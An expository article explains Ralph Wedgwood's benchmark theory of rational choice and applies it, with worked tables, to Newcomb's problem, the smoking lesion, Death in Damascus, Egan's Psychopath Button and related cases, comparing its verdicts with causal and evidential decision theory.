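# How Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory handles Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and related cases

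## How benchmark theory scores an option

Benchmark theory (BT) is a rule in philosophical decision theory for choosing rationally under uncertainty, given your beliefs and values. Its two older rivals are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under BT, an option scores well if, supposing you choose it, you can expect it to compare well with your other options in the same circumstances. How good the circumstances themselves are doesn't affect the score.

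Ralph Wedgwood set out benchmark theory in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, a draft reply to Andy Egan's "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" (2007). In Egan's best-known case, the Psychopath Button, it can be rational under CDT to press a button even though pressing it is a near-certain sign that it will kill you. The theory's name comes from Briggs's *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), which argued that EDT, CDT and BT all face counterexamples. Wedgwood's finished article went online in 2011, and his *Published Articles* lists it in volume 190 of *Synthese* (2013).

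### Where CDT and EDT differ

According to both CDT and EDT, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, you divide the ways your situation may be into hypotheses, exactly one of which is true (a partition). You then average how good the option would be under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's probability. Wedgwood finds that the theories differ in both the partition and the probabilities they use.

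EDT can use any partition, but CDT needs a partition into states of nature, which are ways the world may be that you are certain your choice cannot affect. Rain today is a state of nature, but your getting wet is not, since you can carry an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents David Lewis's version of CDT as using "dependency hypotheses", which are complete accounts of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now.

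For its weights, CDT uses the probabilities you now give the states, written P(S). EDT uses conditional probabilities, P(S given A), which express how likely a state is on the supposition that you choose option A. A state can be likely given one option and unlikely given another even if neither has any influence on it, because your choice can be evidence about the world. With U(A and S) for the value of option A in state S, the two formulas are:

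CDT: expected utility of A = sum over states S of P(S) × U(A and S)

EDT: expected utility of A = sum over states S of P(S given A) × U(A and S)

Benchmark theory uses the states of nature from causal decision theory and the conditional probabilities from evidential decision theory. Unlike both, it averages an option's comparative value in each state rather than its value. The comparative value is how far the option's value lies above or below the benchmark, a reference value for that state.

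### The procedure

To work out what BT recommends in a given case:

1. List the options open to you.
2. List the states of nature. Exactly one of them must obtain, and your choice must have no effect on which.
3. Enter the value of each option in each state. Wedgwood leaves open whether these numbers measure your preferences or how good the act would be in some more objective sense.
4. Average the values in each state's column. That average is the state's benchmark, b(S).
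5. Subtract the benchmark from every value in its column, which leaves the comparative values.
6. For each option, multiply its comparative value in each state by the probability of that state given that you choose that option, and add up the results. The total is the option's score.
7. Choose the option with the highest score. If several tie for the top, any of them is rational.

As a formula:

score(A) = sum over states S of P(S given A) × [U(A and S) − b(S)]

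Wolfgang Schwarz's *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (2013) states the rule in this general form, with the benchmark as the average over all the options. Wedgwood's draft first states it for only two options, where the benchmark is the midpoint and each comparative value is half the gap between the options. Wedgwood is wary of using the plain average when there are more options, because terrible options that nobody would consider lower the benchmark.

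Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him and the effort of studying is worth −1. With "pass" and "fail" as the columns, studying is worth 9 and −1, and not studying is worth 10 and 0. The benchmarks are 9.5 and −0.5, so studying has a comparative value of −0.5 in both columns and scores lower than not studying whatever the probabilities are.

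EDT can handle this partition. If the student has a 0.9 chance of passing if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't, the expected utilities are 8 for studying and 3 for not studying. BT can't handle it, but the partition is illegitimate because passing depends partly on whether he studies, and so is not a state of nature. Proper states would be facts already settled about him and the exam, such as that he would pass it only if he studied.

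### Taking an umbrella

Suppose you are deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.4 whatever you do. Taking the umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry.

| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking it | 6 | 8 |
| Value of leaving it | 0 | 10 |
| Benchmark | 3 | 9 |
| Comparative value of taking it | +3 | −1 |
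| Comparative value of leaving it | −3 | +1 |

The score for taking the umbrella is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1) = +0.6, and the score for leaving it is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.6, so you should take it. The expected utilities in CDT are 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 for taking it and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 for leaving it, which gives the same verdict and the same gap of 1.2 between the options.

If you multiply out the formula, an option's score is its expected utility (with conditional probabilities) minus the expected benchmark. Here the expected benchmark is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6, and subtracting it from 7.2 and 6.0 gives the two scores. If the states have the same probabilities whichever option you choose, you subtract the same amount from every option's expected utility, so their order cannot change. BT and CDT therefore agree whenever the states are probabilistically independent of the choice.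 EDT agrees too, since conditional and unconditional probabilities are then equal. This reasoning holds even if the benchmark isn't an average, and Wedgwood notes that the benchmark's position makes no difference in such cases.

Now suppose your choice is evidence about the weather, because falling air pressure makes you slightly uneasy without your noticing, and you tend to reach for the umbrella when uneasy. Rain has probability 0.7 given that you take the umbrella and 0.2 given that you leave it. If you think you are 40 per cent likely to take it, the overall probability of rain is still 0.4, so the figures for CDT don't change.

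| | Take the umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, expected utility | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| EDT, expected utility | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| BT, score | +1.8 | +0.2 |

EDT now favours leaving the umbrella at home, because leaving it is a sign of a dry day and dry days are better on the whole. The expected benchmark is therefore higher given that you leave the umbrella (7.8) than given that you take it (4.8). EDT counts this difference in favour of leaving the umbrella, although leaving it does nothing to prevent rain. BT subtracts this expected benchmark from each option's EDT score, so it measures how well each option does relative to the benchmark for the kind of day it indicates.

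BT still differs from CDT. The gap between the options is 1.6 in BT and 1.2 in CDT, and with other numbers the verdicts can differ as well. According to Wedgwood, the verdicts on two options can differ only if the states are not independent of the choice and neither option is at least as good as the other in every state.

### Why the probabilities are conditional

Wedgwood argues for using conditional probabilities from an example about belief. Take the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." It could be true of you, and your evidence might even make it nearly certain. But if you believed it, you would believe that it is raining, which would make the second half false. So it would be irrational to believe it, however strong your evidence. Wedgwood's explanation is that, when forming a belief, you should be guided by the proposition's probability on the supposition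 that you believe it, which here is very low.

He thinks choice works the same way. Reasoning about what is the case aims at believing truths, and it isn't enough for the truths to be out there. Reasoning about what to do aims at choosing an act and, by choosing it, bringing about something good. There may be acts that would turn out wonderfully if you did them without having chosen to, and whose good results the choosing itself would prevent. An assessment that left the choosing out would get such acts wrong. (Wedgwood puts aside the problem of people who choose an act and then fail to do it, through temptation or an unsteady hand, by considering only options that you are practically certain to carry out once you have chosen them.)

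The analogy is loose in an important way, though, because believing the sentence about rain *makes* it false. In the cases that divide EDT from CDT, choosing an option is evidence about the state of nature but doesn't affect it. A causal decision theorist can accept everything about the rain example and explain it in her own terms by saying that if you were to believe the sentence, it would be false.

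Wedgwood considers this rival explanation in a note. He replies that your degrees of belief at any one time should fit together as probabilities do, and he cites a result of Lewis's to show that the probabilities of "if I were to" conditionals are not guaranteed to do so. This seems to be a problem for only some forms of CDT. Lewis's own formula contains no probabilities of conditionals. James Joyce's version replaces them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, with "probability images", which move the probability of worlds where you don't perform an act to nearby worlds where you do. The argument from belief makes conditional probabilities reasonable to try, but the stronger support for them has to come from Egan's cases, where the verdict Wedgwood finds intuitive depends on what your choice would reveal about you.

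### Why only comparisons within a state count

The other half of the design comes from the exchange in *The Lord of the Rings* that gave the paper its title. Frodo wishes the troubles of his age had not come in his lifetime. Gandalf answers that everyone who sees such times wishes the same, but that "all we have to decide is what to do with the time that is ...".

Wedgwood reads "the time" as the actual state of nature, including everything in it that you can't change. To decide, you need to know which of your options are better and which are worse in that state, not whether the state itself is pleasant or nasty. On this view, the objectively right choice is any option that is at least as good in the actual state as every alternative.

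When you don't know which state is actual, you have to compare states somehow. Wedgwood suggests that only the differences between options within each state should count in this comparison. You may weigh how much better off the umbrella leaves you in rain against how much worse off it leaves you in dry weather, but not the value of a dry day against that of a wet one.

CDT already has this feature. Suppose your garden badly needs water, so rain is worth an extra 10 to you whatever you carry. CDT's expected utilities become 11.2 and 10.0, and the gap between them is still 1.2. In BT, the benchmark for rain rises from 3 to 13 along with the values, so the scores don't change. But in the version where your choice is evidence about the weather, EDT's figures go from 6.6 and 8.0 to 13.6 and 10.0, and its verdict flips to taking the umbrella. The umbrella is no more useful than before, but taking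 it is evidence of rain, which you now want.

Wedgwood explains the contrast by analogy with utilitarianism, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen. In the analogy, each state is a group of people, and its probability is the size of the group. If the population is fixed, a utilitarian comparing two policies needs to know only how much each group would gain or lose by the change, because the groups' absolute levels of welfare cancel out. CDT compares options in the same way. EDT is like a choice between policies that also change the size of each group, so the absolute levels matter. In BT, too, the states' probabilities vary from option to option, so unlike CDT, it needs a benchmark to remove the absolute levels.

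Gandalf's principle is compatible with any reference value that rises and falls with its column. You could measure how far each option falls short of the best option in the state, which is its regret, or how far it exceeds the worst, which Wedgwood calls relief. He uses a pair of examples to reject both measures for the two-option case.

- Choosing A makes it almost certain that B would have been slightly better, while choosing B makes it almost certain that A would have been far better. Either way you expect to have picked the worse option, so relief is zero for both and they tie. Wedgwood finds it obvious that A is the smaller mistake.
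- Choosing A makes it almost certain that A is slightly better than B, while choosing B makes it almost certain that B is far better than A. Now regret is zero for both, and Wedgwood thinks there is an obvious reason to prefer B.

Using the midpoint as the benchmark gives Wedgwood the answer he wants in both examples. If the small gap is 2 and the large gap is 100, A and B score about −1 and −50 in the first example and about +1 and +50 in the second.

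The second answer is harder to derive from Gandalf's remark than the first. There, whether you chose A or B, you would expect to be in a state where your choice was the best option, so by Wedgwood's standard it would almost certainly be objectively right. B wins because it would beat the option you didn't take by a larger margin. A reader who thinks that margin is irrelevant could keep the states of nature, the conditional probabilities and the rule against comparing levels across states, and still measure options by regret.

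## Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The best-known case that divides EDT from CDT is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). You know that a reliable predictor forecast your choice yesterday, and that she put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box and left it empty if she expected you to two-box.

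Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states some conditions that usually go unstated. You have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and nothing can change their contents. Nothing you know about yourself should alter your confidence that she predicted your choice correctly. The contents of the opaque box are therefore a state of nature, and your choice is evidence about them but does not affect them.

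If a dollar is worth one unit of value, the figures are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Value of two-boxing | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Benchmark | 1,000,500 | 500 |
| Comparative value of one-boxing | −500 | −500 |
| Comparative value of two-boxing | +500 | +500 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. In EDT, the expected utility of one-boxing is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. So EDT favours one-boxing, as it does whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

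If you now assign probability p to the opaque box being full, CDT gives one-boxing an expected utility of 1,000,000p and two-boxing an expected utility of 1,000,000p + 1,000. As Spencer and Wells point out in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, the expected utility of two-boxing is 1,000 higher whatever the value of p.

In BT, one-boxing scores 0.99 × (−500) + 0.01 × (−500) = −500, and two-boxing scores +500. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect these scores, because each option has the same comparative value under both predictions.

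Near-perfect prediction might change the problem, though. Neal argues that a predictor could achieve it only by simulating your thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulation would be conscious too. You then couldn't tell whether you were the real chooser or the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that CDT would then favour one-boxing. The BT calculation above wouldn't apply, because you couldn't be certain that your choice had no effect on the contents.

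### When one of two options is dominant

BT favours two-boxing because of a general result about choices between two options. Suppose A strictly dominates B, which means that the gap between them, g(S) = U(A and S) − U(B and S), is positive in every state S. The benchmark is the midpoint, so A's comparative value is +g(S)/2 and B's is −g(S)/2. The scores are:

score(A) = sum over states S of P(S given A) × g(S)/2

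score(B) = −[sum over states S of P(S given B) × g(S)/2]

The probabilities in each sum are never negative and add up to 1, so the score for A is a weighted average of positive numbers and must be positive. By the same reasoning, the score for B is negative. A therefore scores higher whatever the probabilities are, so it doesn't matter what your choice is evidence of. If A only weakly dominates B, they can tie only if each choice would make you certain that you were in a state where A and B are equally good.

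Wedgwood says that when one of two options is dominant, the benchmark's position makes no difference. This is true of the benchmarks for regret and relief, which rise and fall with the payoffs in each state, but not of every benchmark. If the benchmark is 0 in every state, BT's scores equal EDT's expected utilities, and one-boxing scores higher than two-boxing.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should always reject dominated options. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers who think it is sometimes rational to choose an option even when another is better in every state of nature. They begin with cases like the Frustrater, in which you can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has tried to put the whole $100 in the box you won't take. (If she expected you to take the envelope, she put $50 in each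 box.) Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope. CDT never permits this, because the expected utilities of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one box has an expected utility of 50 or more. They build their counterexamples to the dominance principle from cases of this kind, and then defend two-boxing on other grounds.

### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem is an unreliable test of decision theories because people disagree about the answer. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) describes lay intuitions as "notoriously split", although most decision theorists favour two-boxing. People tend to agree more about medical versions of the problem.

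In the smoking lesion case, some people have a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer by separate routes, and smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Let smoking be worth +10 to you and cancer −100. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. The probability that you have the lesion is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you abstain.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
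| Value of smoking | −90 | +10 |
| Value of abstaining | −100 | 0 |
| Benchmark | −95 | +5 |
| Comparative value of smoking | +5 | +5 |
| Comparative value of abstaining | −5 | −5 |

In EDT, smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70, and abstaining has 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20, so you should abstain. In CDT, if your present probability of having the lesion is q, the expected utilities are 10 − 100q for smoking and −100q for abstaining, so smoking is better by 10 whatever the value of q. BT scores smoking at +5 and abstaining at −5.

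*Egan and Agents* quotes an example with the same structure from the philosopher Huw Price. A chocolate lover who suffers from migraines learns that a pre-migrainous bodily state causes both his craving for chocolate and the later headache, and that chocolate doesn't cause his migraines. He might as well eat the chocolate, as CDT and BT both imply. But EDT seems to imply that he should refrain, because eating chocolate is a sign that a migraine is coming.

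In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs writes that CDT and BT "seem to get things right" in medical cases, while EDT seems to get them wrong. Wedgwood's draft doesn't discuss a medical case, but the dominance result above applies to any medical case with this structure.

### Using the evidence without managing the news

David Lewis accused EDT of "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". Someone who gives up smoking in the lesion case gets the good news that she probably has no lesion, but she loses a pleasure worth 10 without making herself any healthier.

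This charge does not apply to BT, because subtracting the expected benchmark removes the value of the news, as it did in the umbrella example. The expected benchmark is 0.8 × (−95) + 0.2 × 5 = −75 if you smoke and 0.2 × (−95) + 0.8 × 5 = −15 if you abstain. Abstaining therefore indicates circumstances that are better by 60. In EDT, those 60 units count in favour of abstaining and the 10 units of pleasure count against it, so abstaining comes out ahead by 50. In BT, only the 10 units in favour of smoking remain.

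EDT therefore recommends abstaining only if the disutility of cancer is more than about 16.7. BT's scores stay at +5 and −5 however bad cancer is.

In benchmark theory, the evidence your choice gives about which state you are in can still count. If the gap between two options is larger in some states than in others, an option can gain from being evidence that you are in a state where it is much better than the other, even though choosing it doesn't bring that state about. But such evidence can't lead you to choose the dominated one of two options, so it never makes you give up a sure gain, as evidential decision theory does in the smoking lesion case.

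Andy Egan has asked whether the complaint applies to some of Wedgwood's later work. In *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* (2023), a draft of a chapter published in the collection *Engaging Raz* in 2025, Wedgwood measures how far an act falls short of the best available act in each virtue, such as justice or prudence. He weights the shortfall in each possible world by that world's probability given that you perform the act, then adds up the results, weighted by how much each virtue matters. You have most reason to choose the act with the lowest total. The draft uses conditional probabilities, as BT does, but it doesn't mention BT or divide the possibilities into states of nature.

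In *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, “Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics”*, Egan (2023) suggested that Wedgwood's approach may face "news-management complaints". Background conditions can affect how virtuous an act is, and the act can be evidence about those conditions.

If prudence is the only virtue involved, the verdict in the lesion case depends on how you measure an act's shortfall. If you measure it from the best act in the same state, smoking has a shortfall of 0 and abstaining has a shortfall of 10, with or without the lesion, so you should smoke. If you measure it from the best outcome in the whole table, which is smoking without the lesion, the expected shortfalls are 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 for smoking and 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 10 = 30 for abstaining, so you should abstain, as EDT says. The draft's formula doesn't rule out the second method, but Wedgwood could defend the first, since he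 insists that he is measuring the virtue of acts and not the value of whole worlds, and smoking doesn't seem less prudent just because you happen to have a lesion.

### The argument that one-boxers end up richer

The most common objection to two-boxing is that it leaves people poorer. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000. Everyone can see this in advance. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argued in 2012 that one-boxing is rational if everyone knows it does better on average. If they are right, Newcomb's problem counts against BT as much as against CDT.

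Two-boxers usually reply that one-boxers are richer because the predictor left them more money. Someone who walks away with the million could have had another $1,000, and someone who finds the opaque box empty would have got nothing by taking it alone. Wedgwood similarly objects that the argument compares one-boxing in a good state with two-boxing in a bad one, when you can't choose which state you're in. This explains the two-boxer's position well, but it won't convince a one-boxer who thinks you should compare across states.

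Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives a reply that doesn't depend on accepting two-boxing. He describes a game in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer. You see how a fair coin lands, but a demon doesn't. You announce "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon predicted with near-perfect accuracy what you would announce after each result.

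After heads, Up pays you 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if he doesn't, while Down pays nothing. So everyone announces Up after heads. After tails, Up pays 28 if he guesses correctly and 40 if he doesn't, and Down pays 44 or 0. If the demon expects Up both times, he learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random. He also guesses at random if you surprise him with Down. If he expects Down after tails, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails. Your expected payoffs after tails are therefore:

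| | Demon expected Up after tails | Demon expected Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

EDT compares 34 with 44 and favours Down. In BT, the benchmarks are 28 and 42, so Up scores about +6 and Down about +2. A follower of EDT therefore reveals the coin every time, and gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of BT always announces Up and keeps the demon guessing. That earns an average of 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. (Weatherson gives this result for a theory of Dmitri Gallow's, which he groups with Wedgwood's because they agree about choices like this one.)

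Followers of EDT also do worse in an earlier example by Ian Wells. Ahmed objected that the people in that example weren't in equivalent situations, because they had different expectations about their own later choices. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. In Weatherson's own game, everyone has the same beliefs when the coin lands tails.

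Weatherson doesn't think the game refutes EDT. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, followers of EDT would win more on average, even though the choice after tails would be the same. He concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently appeal to average winnings. People can still use that argument if they hold a different kind of theory, on which you should follow the policy it would have been best to adopt in the first place.

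### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have a different reply to the lesion case, the "tickle defence", which denies that EDT recommends abstaining. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them an urge to smoke, and you can tell whether you have the urge. Suppose you do, and that this alone makes the probability of the lesion 0.9. Smoking then gives you no further evidence about the lesion, so the probability is 0.9 whether you smoke or abstain. The expected utilities are −80 for smoking and −90 for abstaining, so EDT recommends smoking. If you don't have the urge, the probability of the lesion is lower but still the same for both options, and smoking is still better by 10. The defence doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it, because he stipulates that nothing you know about yourself affects how reliable the prediction is.

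Wolfgang Schwarz examines the defence in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He identifies two assumptions in the defence. The first is that the lesion influences smoking through your desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the lesion instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that your real option in that case is to try to smoke, and that trying isn't evidence of the lesion. BT's defenders can't rely much on van Fraassen's version anyway, since Wedgwood considers only options that you are practically certain to carry out.

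The second assumption is that you know your own desires, and Schwarz thinks the defence is weak here. EDT requires you to maximise expected utility given your beliefs and desires, which you could do without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that deliberating would reveal a hidden desire, because as you decided to smoke you would become confident that you were going to smoke. Schwarz answers that by the time you are certain you will smoke, you have already decided, and that before then smoking would still be bad news.

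Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't require full knowledge of your desires. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining because smoking is bad news, and you know that this would be your only reason for abstaining. Then abstaining would show that you follow EDT but not whether you have the lesion, so smoking wouldn't be bad news after all.

To get around this, Schwarz describes a gene that causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, because you don't know how strong your desire is. You slightly prefer smoking to not smoking, but care much more about avoiding cancer. Abstaining would be excellent news, so EDT favours it, while CDT favours smoking. BT also favours smoking, because it is better for you whether or not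 you have the gene. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence of EDT doesn't work for every version of the smoking lesion, though it may well work for the versions people are likely to meet in real life.

Briggs accepts the defence for a wide range of situations, and thinks EDT, CDT and BT all give the verdicts we want in them. The medical cases therefore support BT less than they first appear to. The defence could also undermine the cases that are supposed to favour BT over CDT. If you could know in advance everything that pressing the button in Egan's Psychopath Button would reveal about you, the states would be independent of your choice, and BT and CDT would agree. Wedgwood believes this defence of CDT fails, but doesn't argue for that in the draft.

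Even if the tickle defence fails completely, these cases can give you a reason to prefer BT to EDT but not to CDT, because CDT also favours two-boxing and smoking. There are also other ways to reach these verdicts. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT in which, when you can tell in advance that your act would be misleading evidence, you pretend that the state is equally likely whichever option you choose. In the lesion case this gives smoking an advantage of 10, as in CDT, and the paper argues that the modified theory also gives the intuitive answer in Egan's case.

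## Death in Damascus, the Psychopath Button and other two-option cases without a dominant option

When neither of two options is dominant, BT can disagree with CDT as well as with EDT. In most of the cases below, your choice would make you practically certain which state you are in. The calculations use complete certainty unless they give other probabilities.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus in 1978, adapting a much older story. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) quotes their version. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, filled in weeks ago using highly reliable predictions, and the man will die only if he is in the city named in the book.

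In the version in *Tournament Decision Theory*, you start in Aleppo. Surviving is worth 1000 to you and dying is worth 0.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in Aleppo | 0 | 1000 |
| Value of going to Damascus | 1000 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 500 | 500 |
| Comparative value of staying | −500 | +500 |
| Comparative value of going | +500 | −500 |

If you stay in Aleppo, Death is almost certainly there too, so staying scores −500. Going to Damascus also scores −500, so BT permits either. EDT also permits either, because both options have an expected utility of 0.

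CDT's advice depends on your present probability that Death is in Damascus. If this is a, the expected utilities are 1000(1 − a) for staying and 1000a for going, so you should go if a is above 0.5. But since Death's book is reliable, a is almost equal to your probability of staying. CDT therefore tells you to go if you expect to stay, and to stay if you expect to go.

Podgorski thinks that the tie is intuitively right and that predictions about your own choice shouldn't settle what you ought to do. Someone who knows she is lazy and will probably never leave Aleppo shouldn't count her laziness as a reason to go to Damascus. BT and EDT avoid this problem because they use only probabilities conditional on each choice.

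The choice is also unstable, because neither option is ratifiable. Whichever option you suppose you will take, the other has the higher expected utility. Some philosophers hold that a rational choice must be ratifiable, which would mean that you can't choose rationally here. In a note to his draft, Wedgwood allows that Death in Damascus may be a paradox of this kind. This is hard to reconcile with his rule for two options, under which a choice is rational if its score is no lower than the other's, so both cities are rational choices.

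The tie disappears if you have a reason to prefer one city. Suppose your friends and family live in Aleppo, and being there is worth an extra 100 to you whether you live or die.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in Aleppo | 100 | 1100 |
| Value of going to Damascus | 1000 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 550 | 550 |
| Comparative value of staying | −450 | +550 |
| Comparative value of going | +450 | −550 |

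Staying now scores −450 and going scores −550, so staying is the rational choice under BT. It is also the rational choice under EDT, where staying has an expected utility of 100 and going has 0. The gap is 100 in both theories because the two states have the same benchmark, so neither choice is evidence for a state with a higher one.

Under CDT, the expected utilities are 1100 − 1000a for staying and 1000a for going, so you should go if a is above 0.55. Neither option is ratifiable in this version either. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes the simple causal theorist as trapped in indecision and notes that Gibbard and Harper thought this was correct. Podgorski disagrees, since it seems clear to him that you should stay.

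### The Psychopath Button

In Andy Egan's case, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them all dead, but you would much rather live than die with them. You think you probably aren't a psychopath, but you are almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button.

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing | −90 | +10 |
| Value of refraining | 0 | 0 |
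| Benchmark | −45 | +5 |
| Comparative value of pressing | −45 | +5 |
| Comparative value of refraining | +45 | −5 |

Pressing scores −45 and refraining scores −5, so you should refrain under BT. (When Wedgwood applies BT to the case, he changes −90 to −100, which gives −50 and −5.) Refraining is also better under EDT, by 0 to −90. Under CDT, pressing has an expected utility of 10 − 100p, where p is your present probability of being a psychopath, so you should press if p is below 0.1, even though you are almost certain that you will die if you do.

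BT favours refraining by 40, and EDT favours it by 90. The 50-unit difference comes from the good news that you aren't a psychopath, which BT doesn't count. BT favours refraining because pressing indicates that you are a psychopath, and pressing would be a serious mistake if you were one.

Wedgwood also uses the case against the ratifiability requirement. If you will refrain, you are almost certainly not a psychopath, so pressing looks better by 10. Refraining is therefore unratifiable, but he thinks it is still clearly the rational choice.

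### The smaller shortfall

In all three cases, you can expect to have chosen the worse option whatever you do. An option's shortfall is how much better the other option can be expected to be, given that you choose the first. BT scores each option relative to the midpoint between the two, so its score is minus half its shortfall. In an unstable choice between two options, BT therefore favours the one with the smaller shortfall. In the second Damascus case, the shortfall is 900 for staying and 1100 for going, so BT favours staying. In the Psychopath Button, it is 90 for pressing and 10 for refraining, so BT favours refraining.

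A more general formula covers any choice between two options, even if your choice is weak evidence about the state. With g(S) again standing for how much better A is than B in state S, subtracting one score from the other gives:

score(A) − score(B) = sum over states S of ½[P(S given A) + P(S given B)] × g(S)

The weight on each gap is the average of the state's two conditional probabilities, which is also the probability the state would have if you thought you were equally likely to choose A or B. So with two options, BT always gives the same verdict as CDT would if you were evenly split about what you will do. In the Psychopath Button, an even split makes p equal to 0.5, and CDT then favours refraining by 40, as BT does.

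A causal decision theorist who is almost sure she won't press the button can ask why she should reason as if she were equally likely to press it or not. A benchmark theorist can answer that her confidence is a prediction about the choice she is trying to make, so it shouldn't count for or against either option. That answer has some force, but a reason to ignore the prediction doesn't by itself justify treating the two options as equally likely.

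### The Murder Lesion

BT permits smoking in the smoking lesion case, but it could still forbid an act in a case about another lesion. In Egan's Murder Lesion, which Armendt also quotes, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him would be very good for her, and missing would be very bad. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she would hit him if she did. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

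Suppose that hitting Alfred is worth +10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0, and that Mary would miss if she had the lesion and hit if she didn't. If shooters always have the lesion and others never do, shooting scores −15 and not shooting scores −5, so under BT she should not shoot.

Smoking is better than abstaining by 10 with or without the smoking lesion, so evidence about that lesion doesn't bear on which option is better. But shooting is better than not shooting by 10 if Mary lacks her lesion and worse by 30 if she has it, so evidence about her lesion is evidence about which option is better.

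BT doesn't always give Egan's verdict, though. Armendt uses +10 for a hit and −10 for a miss. If the correlation is perfect, shooting and not shooting then both score −5, and BT permits either. With a weaker correlation, BT can even require Mary to shoot. If 80 per cent of people who shoot have the lesion and 10 per cent of people who don't shoot have it, shooting scores −3 and not shooting scores −4. EDT still recommends not shooting, which scores 0 against −6 for shooting. Egan thinks shooting is irrational because Mary can expect it to have the worse outcome, but BT also takes into account how much she would expect to lose by not shooting.

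### Can CDT explain these cases?

Armendt thinks that Egan's argument misapplies CDT. According to CDT, Mary should do what has the best expected outcome given her current beliefs, not the beliefs she started with. At first she thinks she doesn't have the lesion, so shooting has the better expected outcome. But leaning towards shooting is evidence that she does have it, and if she takes this into account, not shooting has the better expected outcome. Armendt suspects that Egan's intuition comes from taking this one step and then stopping. If Mary continued, leaning against shooting would be evidence that her aim is good, which would make shooting look better again.

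James Joyce, as Armendt explains, also requires you to use all the freely available relevant information before you decide, including what you learn about yourself by deliberating. Your beliefs then keep changing until the options have equal expected utility. This happens when your probability of being a psychopath is 0.1 in Egan's button case, and when your probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.55 in the second Damascus case. At that point, you may pick either option. Armendt doesn't think you always have to reach this point, because deliberation can take too much time or effort, but he agrees that someone who foresees the result can "just pick".

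This is a good reply to the charge that CDT recommends what you confidently expect to turn out worse. If you press when the expected utilities are equal, you aren't yet confident that you are a psychopath. But CDT still permits you to press, and anyone who presses will almost certainly die. It also permits you to leave Aleppo in the second Damascus case. If Egan and Podgorski are right that only one option is rational, Joyce's requirement doesn't give the right answer.

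Joyce has suggested that the intuition against pressing or shooting may come from framing and loss aversion. Armendt prefers his own explanation, but points out that the same problems arise when the outcomes are small prizes and penalties, where an intuition about avoiding death would have less influence.

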